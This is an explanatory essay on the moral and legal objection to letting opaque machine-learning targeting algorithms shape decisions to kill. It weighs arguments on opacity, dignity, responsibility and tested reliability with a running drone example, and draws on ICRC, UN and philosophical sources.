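# The objection to opaque algorithms in decisions to kill

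## What makes a targeting algorithm opaque

A targeting algorithm is software that uses data from sensors or intelligence files to produce a judgment about what or whom to attack. Older ones follow rules that engineers wrote by hand. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples and it adjusts itself until its answers fit them. Such a program is opaque, or a "black box", when people can observe its outputs but cannot follow the reasons for them. Philosophers, lawyers, campaigners and governments have argued for more than a decade about whether such software may have a part in decisions to kill. Much of the argument depends on who cannot follow the reasons and why.

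### From an image to a strike

A drone searching a road for military trucks might take pictures of 640 by 640 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a picture enters the computer as 1,228,800 numbers. A neural network, the usual kind of learned model for images, passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and a learned offset, and replaces any negative sum with zero. A network small enough to run on a drone may hold several million weights.

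The last layer gives one raw number for each category. Suppose it gives 4.0 for "military truck", 1.5 for "civilian truck" and 0 for "anything else". A standard formula raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides by the total, which turns the three into scores of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The top score exceeds the threshold, which someone has set at 0.85, so the software labels the vehicle a military truck. If the drone needs no further permission, it attacks.

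Engineers can explain part of why this vehicle got that label. They can describe the camera, and whoever chose the 0.85 threshold can defend it by pointing out that a lower one would catch more military trucks but also hit more civilian ones. Engineers can also describe the training, in which the weights began as random numbers and a program repeatedly adjusted them to reduce errors on pictures that people had labelled. But nobody wrote a rule that a canvas cover or a third axle marks a military truck. The weights may encode something like that, or they may respond to mud or to the kind of road on which the trucks in the training pictures stood. An engineer who opens the file finds several million numbers, and no single number stands for canvas or mud.

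"Black box" is a slightly misleading name, because nothing is hidden. The drone's engineers can print every multiplication that led from the picture to the output of 0.91, but nobody can shorten the printout into a reason that a person could weigh and accept or reject. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a proposal for judging when military AI is fit for use, is therefore imprecise when it says that tracing how an input leads to an output is functionally impossible in complex networks. In *Deep opacity in AI*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2025) also attributes the problem to a lack of reasons. He argues that people who ask "why?" about a decision want a justification in terms of reasons, which a causal account does not give them.

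A score of 0.91 is easy to misread as a 91 per cent chance that the vehicle is a military truck, but the formula guarantees only that the scores add up to one. Testers have to check whether vehicles with that score are military trucks 91 times in 100, and their result holds for vehicles and conditions like the ones they tested.

A hand-written rule for a ship's radar might treat an object as an incoming missile if it approaches faster than 300 metres per second, flies below 100 metres and fails to answer a friend-or-foe signal. This rule also has thresholds, but speed and altitude mean something outside the software, whereas the drone's score means nothing apart from the network that produced it. An officer who reads the radar rule can object to it before anyone uses it, because a friendly jet flying low and fast with a broken transponder would meet every condition. After a mistake, an engineer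 can find the condition at fault and change it. The drone's engineers have no such condition to change, so they add pictures, retrain the network, and test whether the old error has gone and whether new ones have appeared.

Machine learning does not by itself make an algorithm opaque. A learned model can be as small as a decision tree with three branches, which anyone can read, and a hand-written program with ten thousand interacting rules can be too complex for the people who maintain it to understand. Autonomy and opacity are also separate properties, and a weapon can have either without the other. A weapon does not need machine learning to choose its own target. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) counts eight decades of American weapons with autonomous functions, including a submunition that could search for and attack enemy armoured vehicles.

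### Opaque to whom

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the user's lack of technical training, and the scale at which learned models work. Each needs a different remedy, and confusing them has somewhat harmed the debate.

Secrecy is the simplest cause of opacity. The drone's manufacturer may treat the network's weights and training images as trade secrets, or a defence ministry may classify them. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) adopts the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between proprietary systems, which their creators may understand perfectly well, and systems too complex for any human to understand. A contract or court order can end proprietary secrecy. But armed forces have a reason for secrecy that a bank lacks, because an enemy who learns what the network responds to can disguise its trucks.

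Opacity caused by a lack of training depends on the user. The sergeant who operates the drone may not understand a technical file that the developer reads easily. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which applies Burrell's distinction to the military, points out that a system can be understandable in principle and still opaque in practice to people without the capacity to question it. The paper adds that "illiteracy" is not the only practical limit on human understanding. Time is another, since an engineer with eight seconds to decide would hardly understand the system better than the sergeant.

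Scale remains a problem even when every document is public and every reader is an expert. A ministry with full access to the weights would not learn from that access alone why the vehicle scored 0.91. Scale is also the only one of Burrell's sources of opacity that interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, might remove. A breakthrough in that research would not help a commander whose supplier refuses to hand over the weights.

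Müller classifies cases of opacity by who does not know the reasons for a decision. He calls opacity "shallow" when the people affected cannot learn the reasons but the institution could; his examples include a refused credit card and the message "target identified and engaged". It is "standard" when the analysts do not know either, and "deep" when they could not know however hard they tried. On this view opacity is a relation between a person and a system, so asking whether the drone's network is opaque requires saying to whom. It is opaque to the driver of the truck in every respect, to the sergeant because he lacks training and time, and to the developer because of its scale. The difference between standard and deep opacity matters a good deal for any argument against such weapons, because "nobody knows the reasons yet" supports a moratorium more readily than a permanent ban.

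### Prediction without understanding

Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from people's demands that military AI should "do what we expect it to do" and do so "for intelligible reasons". Holland Michel calls these properties predictability and understandability, and a system can have one without the other.

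Suppose testers run the drone's network on 50,000 pictures of desert roads at midday and it mislabels two vehicles in every hundred. They can then predict roughly how often it will go wrong on a mission over a desert road at midday, but they cannot explain why it makes a particular mistake. A weapon can also be easy to understand but hard to predict. A munition that circles over an area and dives at any radar transmitting on a certain frequency follows a simple rule. Yet nobody can say beforehand where it will strike, or whether it will strike at all, because that depends on who switches on a radar and where they have parked it.

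The two per cent is an expected error rate over many vehicles, so it can't be used to tell whether the vehicle now on the road is among the errors. Someone who has to justify a particular strike may therefore need more than the rate, though it may be enough for a commander planning a campaign.

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended, which is different from predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) observes that a failure can be predictable. If the drone's network mislabels nearly everything in fog, and everyone involved knows it, the network is unreliable in fog but quite predictable, and the sensible order is to keep the drone on the ground.

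A targeting algorithm's behaviour is harder to predict in conditions nobody tested. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when the conditions a system meets in use differ from the data used to build and test it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* gives the example of target-recognition software that excels in clear weather but fails in fog or against camouflage designed to fool it, and contrasts this with mechanical systems, which tend to break in repeatable ways. War constantly produces such shifts, partly because the enemy tries to cause them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that systems may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and notes that the underlying models often come from civilian uses.

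An officer who understands that the radar rule depends on speed can work out what it will do with an aircraft that no one has tested it on. The drone's testers have no such way to predict what it will do in cases they have not tried. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small disturbances in the input can change a network's output chaotically, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same score to the same picture every time, so the framework's contrast between learned models and "deterministic software" is not quite right. But the network has no short description from which people could work out the score of a new picture.

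*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) goes further, arguing that opacity makes some unpredictability unavoidable because nobody can be completely confident how a system will behave without understanding how it works. As stated, this proves little, because nobody can be completely confident how the circling munition will behave either, even though its rule fits in one sentence. The narrower, defensible claim is that confidence in an opaque system is justified only as far as its tests resemble the battlefield, and that people who do not understand the system are poorly placed to judge that resemblance.

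### Weapons that fire and software that advises

The same network, with identical weights and arithmetic, can be used in two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention after someone has activated it. In this case, the drone attacks once the score passes the threshold. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets while a human formally decides. Here, the software draws a box around the truck on a screen, displays 0.91 beside it and waits for an officer to approve the strike.

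Official definitions classify these weapons by the human's role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the United States Department of Defense distinguishes weapons that select and engage targets on their own; human-supervised weapons, whose operators can monitor and halt an engagement; and semi-autonomous weapons, which keep a human "in the loop". On 4 September 2026, the group of governmental experts that discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, adopted an international description by consensus. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without a human operator's intervention. The fully automatic drone fits this description, and so would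 a munition that follows a hand-written rule, because the description does not mention machine learning or opacity.

The advisory version may not clearly fall outside the description. Legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", whereas the adopted wording requires only that they operate together and have the capability. In a network of sensors and analytical programs, the part that finds a target and the part that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, Sari argues, the description could cover assets that are not weapons, because they may feed an autonomous one. A program that advises an officer in one attack could then be a component of an autonomous weapon in another. The wording may yet change, as states have pledged further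 talks on new rules (The News International, 2026).

With the advisory drone, the officer who gives approval seems to supply the reason that the network could not, because the officer can look at the picture and see the canvas cover and the third axle. But this works only if the officer does look. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, can reduce approval to a formality, although *Rethinking Technological Readiness* also reports the opposite failing, in which people reject sound advice outright. Sometimes there is also little to look at, as with software that ranks people by patterns in their phone records and gives the officer a name and a number, but no picture to check them against.

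The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report on computers in military decision-making. In introducing the report, the ICRC says that faster and wider analysis of information might help commanders protect civilians, but that others fear too much reliance on outputs nobody can explain. Müller offers a useful test. He argues that people need to be able to explain the decisions they based on an AI, but do not need the AI to explain its own reasoning. An officer who can say only "the score was 0.91" fails that test, even if they acted sincerely.

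### When people want an explanation

People may want an explanation before an armed force fields a targeting system, at the moment of a strike, or in an investigation afterwards, and the same explanation will rarely suit all three situations.

Before fielding, designers, testers and lawyers have months to ask what the network responds to in general. If they find that it relies on canvas covers, they can expect it to mislabel farmers' trucks, and can retrain it or forbid its use near farms. Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that explanations help designers and troubleshooters more than users in the field.

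At the moment of the strike, the officer has seconds and cares about one vehicle. People disagree about what the officer needs to understand. The campaign group Article 36 wants a ban on systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. It asks that a commander know what will fall within the weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody intends to hit, and how the weapon will behave in its surroundings, but it does not expect operators to become programmers. Much of this is closer to predicting what the weapon will do than to knowing why, and good testing might make such predictions possible where conditions stay within those tested. To learn why the network picked out a particular truck, the officer would also need an explanation method, a technique that produces an account of a single output.

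Suppose, finally, that the truck was a bakery van. Investigators again have time, but they need records. If the drone stored the picture, the version of the weights and the threshold, they can run the picture through the network and get 0.91 again. They can also find out who chose the threshold of 0.85 and which pictures were used in training. This is traceability, the ability to follow an outcome back to the data, design and human choices behind it. It may be enough to assign blame for a careless threshold, but the baker's family would still not know why the network classified the van as a military truck. An explanation produced afterwards would be worse than none unless it had faithfulness, meaning that it described what actually caused the output.

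The objection to opaque algorithms in decisions to kill starts from the moral premise that nobody may kill a person except for reasons that a responsible human can know and judge. Its factual premise is that no human can know the reasons for a decision made with modern machine learning. Its supporters conclude that decisions to kill must not rest on such systems.

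## The moral case against being killed for reasons no one can give

Written out in full, the objection needs a third premise, because the moral and factual premises do not reach the conclusion on their own.

1. Nobody may kill a person except for reasons that a responsible human can know and judge. (Moral)
2. No human can know why a modern machine-learning system produced a particular output. (Factual)
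3. People who let a decision to kill rest on such an output have no other reason that would justify the killing. (Factual, and truer of some uses than of others)
4. Therefore nobody may let a decision to kill rest on such an output. (Conclusion)

The problem is that the argument uses "reasons" in two senses. In the moral premise, a reason is something that could justify killing the truck's driver, for example that he is carrying shells to a gun battery. In the premise about machine learning, it is whatever in the picture and the weights produced the score of 0.91. An officer can have a justifying reason without knowing how the network works. If she watched soldiers load shells into the truck before the software drew a box around it, she can defend the strike even if the score came from mud in the picture. The third premise is meant to exclude officers like her. It is most plausible where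 the drone attacks without human approval, or where an officer approves names drawn from phone records too quickly to check them.

A commander might say that the network's good results in testing are also a reason. People disagree widely about whether a test record can justify killing one particular man, but some defenders of the moral premise clearly want more. The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that humans must determine that lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case".

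### What "whim" can mean

Critics of these weapons may complain that people will die at the whim of an algorithm. Someone who acts on a whim may have no reason, may have a reason they cannot put into words, or may answer to nobody for what they do.

The drone's network does not act at random, because its weights are fixed. Asaro, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, concedes in a footnote that such systems follow fixed, deterministic instructions, apart from unpredictable sensor data and some narrowly limited calculations with probabilities. Some newer software does involve chance. A language model usually picks each word at random, favoring the more likely ones, so an analyst who gives it the same intelligence file twice may get two different lists of suspects. The ICRC warns in an advocacy paper that "non-deterministic AI" greatly increases the unpredictability of autonomous weapons.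 But engineers can remove most of this variation by making the model always take the most likely word, or they can record the random numbers so that investigators can repeat a run.

A deterministic algorithm can still kill arbitrarily. A death squad that killed everyone whose surname had seven letters would follow a consistent rule and could state it, but its victims would still die arbitrarily. The moral premise is therefore that a human must be able to judge the reason for a killing as well as know it.

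In the drone's case, it is more accurate to say that there is a reason but nobody can state it. Nobody can tell whether the score came from a gun mount in the picture, which would help to justify the strike, or from mud, which would not. Soldiers also have hunches they cannot explain, so this kind of whim is not unique to machines.

Arbitrariness in the sense of unaccountable power has less to do with software. The political philosopher Philip Pettit calls power arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to consider the interests and opinions of the people it affects. By this standard a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because nobody would stop the master if he turned cruel. With an algorithm, the people who field it hold the power, so what matters is whether anyone can make them answer for its strikes. A ministry that published all of its drone's code but allowed no court, journalist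 or parliament to question an attack would hold more arbitrary power than an army with an opaque drone and a strict system of inquiries. Opacity still helps officials who want to avoid questions, because they can say that the system flagged the man, and nobody can show that it flagged him for a bad reason.

### Arbitrary killing and human dignity

Asaro's own argument starts from the rights to life and due process. States may override the right to life only in limited circumstances, and he argues that a human has to judge whether those circumstances exist. His main example is the civilian who joins the fighting and so becomes a lawful target. ICRC guidance sets conditions for this: the civilian's act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. Suppose a farmer is digging beside a road at night. He may be burying a bomb or clearing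 a drain, and even if it is a bomb, it may be unclear whether the cousin who drove him there has directly caused any harm. Asaro points out that the ICRC calls these conditions guidelines because they help a person reach a judgement but do not settle it, unlike the rules of chess, which need no interpretation.

He draws two conclusions from this. The first is that computers are likely to do the job badly. He made that prediction in 2012, when he expected such systems to have "highly limited capabilities for learning" at best, and it has not held up well. The second conclusion does not depend on what computers can do. He argues that due process is essentially the right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to human understanding. He therefore holds that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for the human who decides.

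Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, took up this argument in a 2013 UN report, citing Asaro's view that killing without a human decision is inherently arbitrary, a word that also has a technical meaning in human rights law. He then asked whether it might be wrong to let machines decide whom to kill even if they complied with the laws of war and saved lives on average. If so, he wrote, no other consideration could justify using them against either enemy fighters or civilians. His question reflected a belief that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each death. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," Heyns said when he presented the report, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

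Others have since put the same thought in terms of dignity. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law blog, quotes Heyns's later claim that using unmanned systems to deliver force in police work is an "affront to human dignity". Human Rights Watch objects that algorithms reduce people to data points. In *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), the Jesuit Owuamanam draws on humanitarian work in Nigeria to argue for a treaty. For Owuamanam, the wrong is that nobody "holds that death in conscience and chooses it" at the moment a person dies.

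None of these writers needs the premise about machine learning. They call a killing arbitrary when no human judged it, so they would object just as much to a drone that follows one short rule as to one that runs a model with several million weights. Opacity matters only to Asaro's point about due process, because a rule has to be stated before anyone can challenge it.

Amanda Sharkey (2018) argues that opponents of autonomous weapons would be wiser not to rely exclusively on dignity, because other weapons and technologies also compromise it and the concept is ambiguous. Restricting autonomous weapons may also lead to more deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, describes the view that restrictions become ethically problematic if these weapons would kill fewer innocent people. Heyns himself granted that robots would not typically act out of revenge or panic,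 and that they do not rape. If a man died because an army used a frightened conscript instead of a more accurate machine, his mother could fairly ask how concern for dignity had helped him.

Asaro has a good answer to part of this. If a machine can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can, the army can have the machine advise a soldier, who still makes the decision. Nobody then has to choose between dignity and accuracy, provided the soldier has time to decide and a working radio link. But Heyns lists speed and broken communications among the main reasons armed forces want autonomy. When time is too short or the link is down, a defender of the dignity argument has to accept some additional deaths.

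In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argues that even a morally bad decision to kill, if a person makes it, respects the victim's dignity more than any mechanised killing does. This is hard to believe of a massacre by soldiers who hate their victims. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues, more promisingly, that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, because authorisation and routine weaken moral constraints. That claim is empirical, and it makes the argument depend partly on consequences, which the appeal to dignity was supposed to avoid.

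### Reasons owed to people under someone's power

Another argument comes from ordinary institutions such as banks, courts and employers. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanation because they need to know how institutions make decisions about them in order to speak up for their own interests. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, similarly argues that when opaque algorithms help to make life-changing decisions, such as decisions about bail, medical treatment or jobs, they can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals. A woman who learns that a bank refused her a loan because of an old unpaid bill can pay it and apply again, but if the bank cannot tell her why it refused, she does not know what to change.

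Unlike the appeal to dignity, this argument concerns opacity directly, but it is hard to apply to killing because the person killed cannot use an explanation to try again, as a rejected applicant could. Explanations might still help people before a strike. Villagers who live under the drone's flight path have a strong interest in knowing what leads it to fire, since the baker could then take the canvas cover off his van or avoid a certain road. An opaque network deprives them of that knowledge, but so does an army that understands its network and keeps the information secret. Armies have a legitimate motive for secrecy, because enemy drivers could use the same information to avoid being hit.

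The more serious difficulty is that enemies in war do not govern each other. A bank or a court claims authority over the people it deals with, and its duty to give reasons seems to come from that claim. An army claims no authority over the opposing artillery, and few people think it owes the gunners an explanation before it fires. The argument is therefore strongest where an armed force does govern people, as in occupied territory, and in police work. Asaro applies his own principle to autonomous weapons in war and also in border control, crowd control and guarding prisoners, where the duty to give reasons would apply too.

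Defenders can also say that the reasons are owed to someone else. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people who govern with computational systems owe explanations to the whole political community, which has to judge whether they are using their power legitimately. A democracy that kills foreigners with a drone still acts in its citizens' name, so on this view those citizens may demand to know what the drone's system uses as grounds for an attack. This reply is sound, but under it the baker's family can claim an explanation only through the parliament of the country that killed him.

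### Human agency over the decision

The arguments so far mostly concern weapons that fire on their own. Elke Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* considers systems in which a human still approves the attack. Schwarz argues that when software sorts information before a person sees it, the operator becomes one part of a larger system of sensors, networks and screens, which shapes what he notices and what he thinks he can do about it. Most discussion of such systems, she says, wrongly treats the software as a tool like a rifle, which doesn't change the purposes of the person holding it.

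One of her examples is the United States Army's ATLAS programme, which aimed to let the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than they could by hand. The software presents a list of "objects of interest" for a human to choose from, but does not decide whether any of them is hostile. An Army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. On Schwarz's account, the gunner's choice has already been narrowed because he is picking from a list he did not draw up, at a pace the software sets. Asaro raised a cruder version of this worry in 2012. He imagined a poorly trained person pressing a button to approve each target in a stream, and suggested that such a person may be "no better than an automaton".

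As a general argument, this risks ruling out maps, radar screens and staff officers too, since they also shape what a commander notices and no general has ever seen a whole battlefield himself. A defender of Schwarz can answer that a commander who doubts a scout's report can ask what the scout saw and learn from the reply ("two men with a tube, maybe a drainpipe"), but a gunner who doubts an item on an opaque list cannot ask why it is there. How much agency the gunner loses in practice depends on his training, his workload and his willingness to overrule the software, so philosophers cannot settle the question by argument alone.

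Keeping agency may not require understanding the software. O'Connell quotes two quite different standards. Schwarz, in another article, asks for "a clear insight into the AI black box", including the data, where they came from and the logic of the algorithms. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey asks that a person be fully aware of the particular attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, keep the power to call the attack off, and have time to deliberate. None of Sharkey's conditions concerns how the software works, so an officer watching the road through a good camera could meet them all while using a completely opaque network.

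Noel Sharkey's standard seems to be enough, at least when the officer can see for herself what makes the truck a target. It is not enough when the software picks out a man by the pattern of his calls, because she then has no way to assess him independently of the model. Schwarz's demand for insight into the data and the algorithm is much more reasonable in that case. But if eighty names an hour reach one officer, she has 45 seconds for each, and even an excellent explanation that takes two minutes to follow will not restore her agency.

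### Responsibility for mistakes

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody could fairly blame the makers or operators of a learning machine for behaviour they could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in 2007. He argued that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could justly bear the blame for a robot's war crime. He also held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

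The drone cannot be held responsible for a killing, because it is autonomous only in a minimal sense. *Robots and Respect* contrasts this sense, in which a weapon can do something significant without direct human oversight, with the strongest sense, in which it would be a moral agent with free will, responsible for its own actions. Heyns named programmers, manufacturers, commanders and politicians among the people who might be held responsible instead. He asked whether a commander would understand the complex programming well enough to deserve criminal liability, and noted that probably no single person would understand how all of a robot's components interact. If none of these people could suitably be held responsible, the result would be a "responsibility vacuum".

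But Heyns also listed ways to fill this gap in responsibility. States could assign responsibility before using a weapon, divide it among several people, or fit recording devices and review the footage after every death. He thought a robot's digital records might allow better scrutiny than soldiers usually receive. A simpler objection is that a commander who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack is responsible for taking that risk, just as a man who lets a tiger loose in a market is responsible even if he couldn't predict whom it would bite.

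Sparrow's defenders can reply that an army can assign liability by decree, but not blame. An officer who agrees in advance to take responsibility for every strike, including those that no care could have prevented, is closer to an insurer or a scapegoat than to a culprit. This is right, but it leaves a fairly small gap in responsibility. Suppose the testers were careful, the commander kept the drone to desert roads at midday, everyone knew that it mislabelled two vehicles in every hundred, and the bakery van was one of those it mislabelled. Then perhaps nobody is to blame, but that can also be true when a well-maintained shell falls short.

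Explanations would narrow the gap further by making it possible to blame more people. If testers could learn that the network responds to canvas covers, a commander who sent it over farmland could be blamed because he should have known better. This may be one reason for armed forces to be less eager for explanations than their critics are.

### Artillery, mines and the dead

The moral premise requires that some responsible human be able to know the reason for a killing and judge it. It does not require attackers to give their targets that reason. Such a requirement would condemn nearly all of modern war, which most people who hold the premise do not want to do. When an artillery battery shells a crossroads, the people it kills never learn why, but the battery commander can know the reason and judge it. An observer reported an enemy column at the crossroads, and she decided that the column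 was worth the danger to the houses nearby. She has a reason for firing at the people in the column even though she does not know who they are.

An anti-personnel mine is a harder case because its rule is completely transparent: it explodes under anything heavy enough. Yet when a shepherd treads on one, nobody has a reason for killing him. The person who laid it, perhaps months earlier, had a reason for guarding the path but never made any judgement about the shepherd. Asaro counts mines among the precursors of autonomous weapons. If the moral premise applies to each killing, it is enough to condemn mines without the premise about machine learning.

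A 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it, but it is less clear that they joined because they object to mechanical killing. Heyns wrote that the lack of morality in machines was among the reasons for the ban. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) gave a simpler explanation, that states moved from restrictions to a full prohibition in response to the mines' indiscriminate effects. That explanation doesn't depend on a principle about judgement, so the history of mines is better evidence that states will ban weapons that kill the wrong people than that they object to mechanical killing as such.

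The target, the target's family and the public have different uses for an explanation of a decision to kill. The target can use one only while alive, as a warning or a chance to surrender. The baker's family needs one afterwards, because they cannot learn from records alone why the network classified the van as a military truck. The public has little use for the details of one van, but it needs to know whether similar vans keep being hit and how the army justifies continuing.

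Only the commander needs the reason before the strike, and the moral premise depends on her claim to it. If she cannot know why she is killing the driver, the explanations everyone else receives later will describe a decision that nobody was in a position to make. She needs the reason because she owes the driver a judgement, even though he will never hear of it.

### What would remain against a transparent machine

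Suppose interpretability researchers succeed completely, and every output of a targeting network comes with a short, true account of what caused it. The premise that no human can know the reasons would be false, and the objection as a whole would fail. Testers could reject a network that relied on mud, citizens could debate the grounds on which their army kills, and commanders would have fewer excuses. An officer with enough time could do what the commander at the crossroads does. Interpretability research can, in principle, answer this part of the case.

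An army could authorize a drone to kill any adult who carries a rifle in a certain valley. The rule would fit on one page, and before each shot the drone would record exactly which features of the picture met it. The rule is a bad one because shepherds also carry rifles, but anyone who reads it can see that. Even if the army improved the rule until it made no more mistakes than a careful soldier, Asaro, Heyns and Owuamanam would still object, because no human would have decided that this particular person should die. O'Connell writes that even if someone solved the black-box problem, "the missing human conscience is an insurmountable barrier". Kahn (2022), who prefers a different approach, calls the view that society cannot accept an automated decision to take a life "Prohibitionism".

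People can object both to machines deciding to kill and to killings no one can explain, and it takes some care to find out which objection they hold. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of nine countries, separates principled opposition from opposition that depends on a weapon's effects, such as harm to civilians. It measures principled opposition with statements such as the claim that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who agrees with that claim may not care whether the machine's decisions can be explained.

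Campaigns for new rules also keep the two objections roughly apart. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and on those that target people. An ICRC official told reporters that the organisation was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Concern about opacity is relevant mainly to the first ban, although a weapon can be opaque and still fairly predictable. The ban on targeting people would apply to the drone in the valley however clearly it recorded its reasons. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) had already argued for such a ban but stressed that it would not be enough by itself.

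The newest statement of this position is the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), posted on its law blog on 3 December. It calls on states to return urgently to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Two weeks earlier, a conference of the states that belong to the CCW had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, which the ICRC (2026) regretted. The post's title states a principle with no exception for accurate or explainable machines.

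The organisation's detailed case is more cautious than that title. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supports draft requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also proposes a separate ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and on weapons whose target profile represents people. The proposed wording does not mention machine learning, and it would cover a tripwire rule as readily as a neural network. But most of the reasons for the ban concern what might go wrong. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that, if anyone develops them, police forces might use them, and that states and armed groups might acquire and misuse them. These are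 strong reasons today. Better technology could weaken the one about mistakes, but it would do little about the spread of the weapons.

The same paper would allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks and warships, which have people inside them. The ICRC defends this by pointing out that a tank is much less likely than a bus to be civilian when it is struck. That is a sensible argument about risk, but anyone who bases the ban on dignity alone still has to explain why a machine's decision wrongs a rifleman in a valley and not the crew of a tank.

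## The reply that tested reliability is enough

Defenders of opaque weapons can accept the moral premise and argue that a good test record is itself a reason that a responsible human can know and judge. A commander can read the record, compare it with her own soldiers' error rate, and defend it before a court. On this view, she no more needs to understand the inside of the network than a gunner needs to understand the chemistry of the propellant.

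### Knowing when a weapon works

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) starts from weapons that contain no AI. For decades, armed forces have used missiles that home in on radar transmitters, and guns that defend ships by firing at objects with a certain speed and heading. Soldiers learn in training when these weapons work and when they fail. Wood argues that this knowledge is enough for them to use the weapons ethically and lawfully, even if they could not repair or design one.

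Wood then makes a similar case for learned systems. Nobody can say exactly what a drone or a soldier would do in a network of unmapped tunnels, because that depends on what is in the tunnels. People need to know how the drone would respond to any particular thing it might find there. Wood supposes, for the sake of argument, that opacity takes this knowledge away, but claims that explanations would do little to restore it during a mission. If a drone operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations. An explanation written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the drone might encounter a target, so it would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate. Wood also worries that armies would treat explanations as a "check box" and give an explainable weapon to soldiers who had trained only on a similar one.

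This argument is convincing when a supervisor has seconds to decide. It is less convincing for planning, because a commander who knows that the network relies on canvas covers can keep the drone away from farms. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether designers have to explain what they learn to the commander or could just give her a rule about where not to fly.

Wood also assumes that developers act in good faith, meaning that they test the system widely, try to meet the legal duty to review new weapons, and set it to miss more real targets so that it hits fewer wrong ones. The argument depends heavily on this assumption, but an army that is losing has a strong reason to lower the threshold for what counts as a target.

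### Accuracy before explanation in medicine

The argument for accuracy over explanation is most developed in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies moods. Relying on theories that did explain a treatment has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Some conclude that where people understand causes poorly, they should trust careful tests of results more than explanations.

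If an opaque program misses five cancers in every hundred and an interpretable one misses nine, a hospital that insists on the interpretable one will miss four more. Some authors have therefore suggested that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. They point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even to more accurate ones, and that designers must consider this. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can make clinicians who work with software more accurate, in which case the hospital may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

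The same argument applies to weapons. If an opaque network would kill fewer civilians than a readable one, a general who picks the readable one owes the additional victims a justification. But armies often can't check their decisions as doctors can. A hospital usually learns in time which patients had cancer, while an army that destroys a truck from the air may never learn who was driving it, so it cannot easily use its experience to correct its test results. Unlike tumours, enemies can also change their appearance in response to what they learn about the system.

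A medical example shows another way a good test score can mislead. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, and it ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than the others. Asthmatics in the hospital's records did die less often, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. The network had therefore learned patients' risk under the usual treatment, not their risk without it. A doctor who used it to choose whom to send home would have put asthmatics in great danger.

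Software that picks out suspected fighters could have the same fault. If engineers train it on lists that intelligence analysts drew up, and test it on more of those lists, a high score shows that it agrees with the analysts. The score would be just as high if the analysts had often been wrong.

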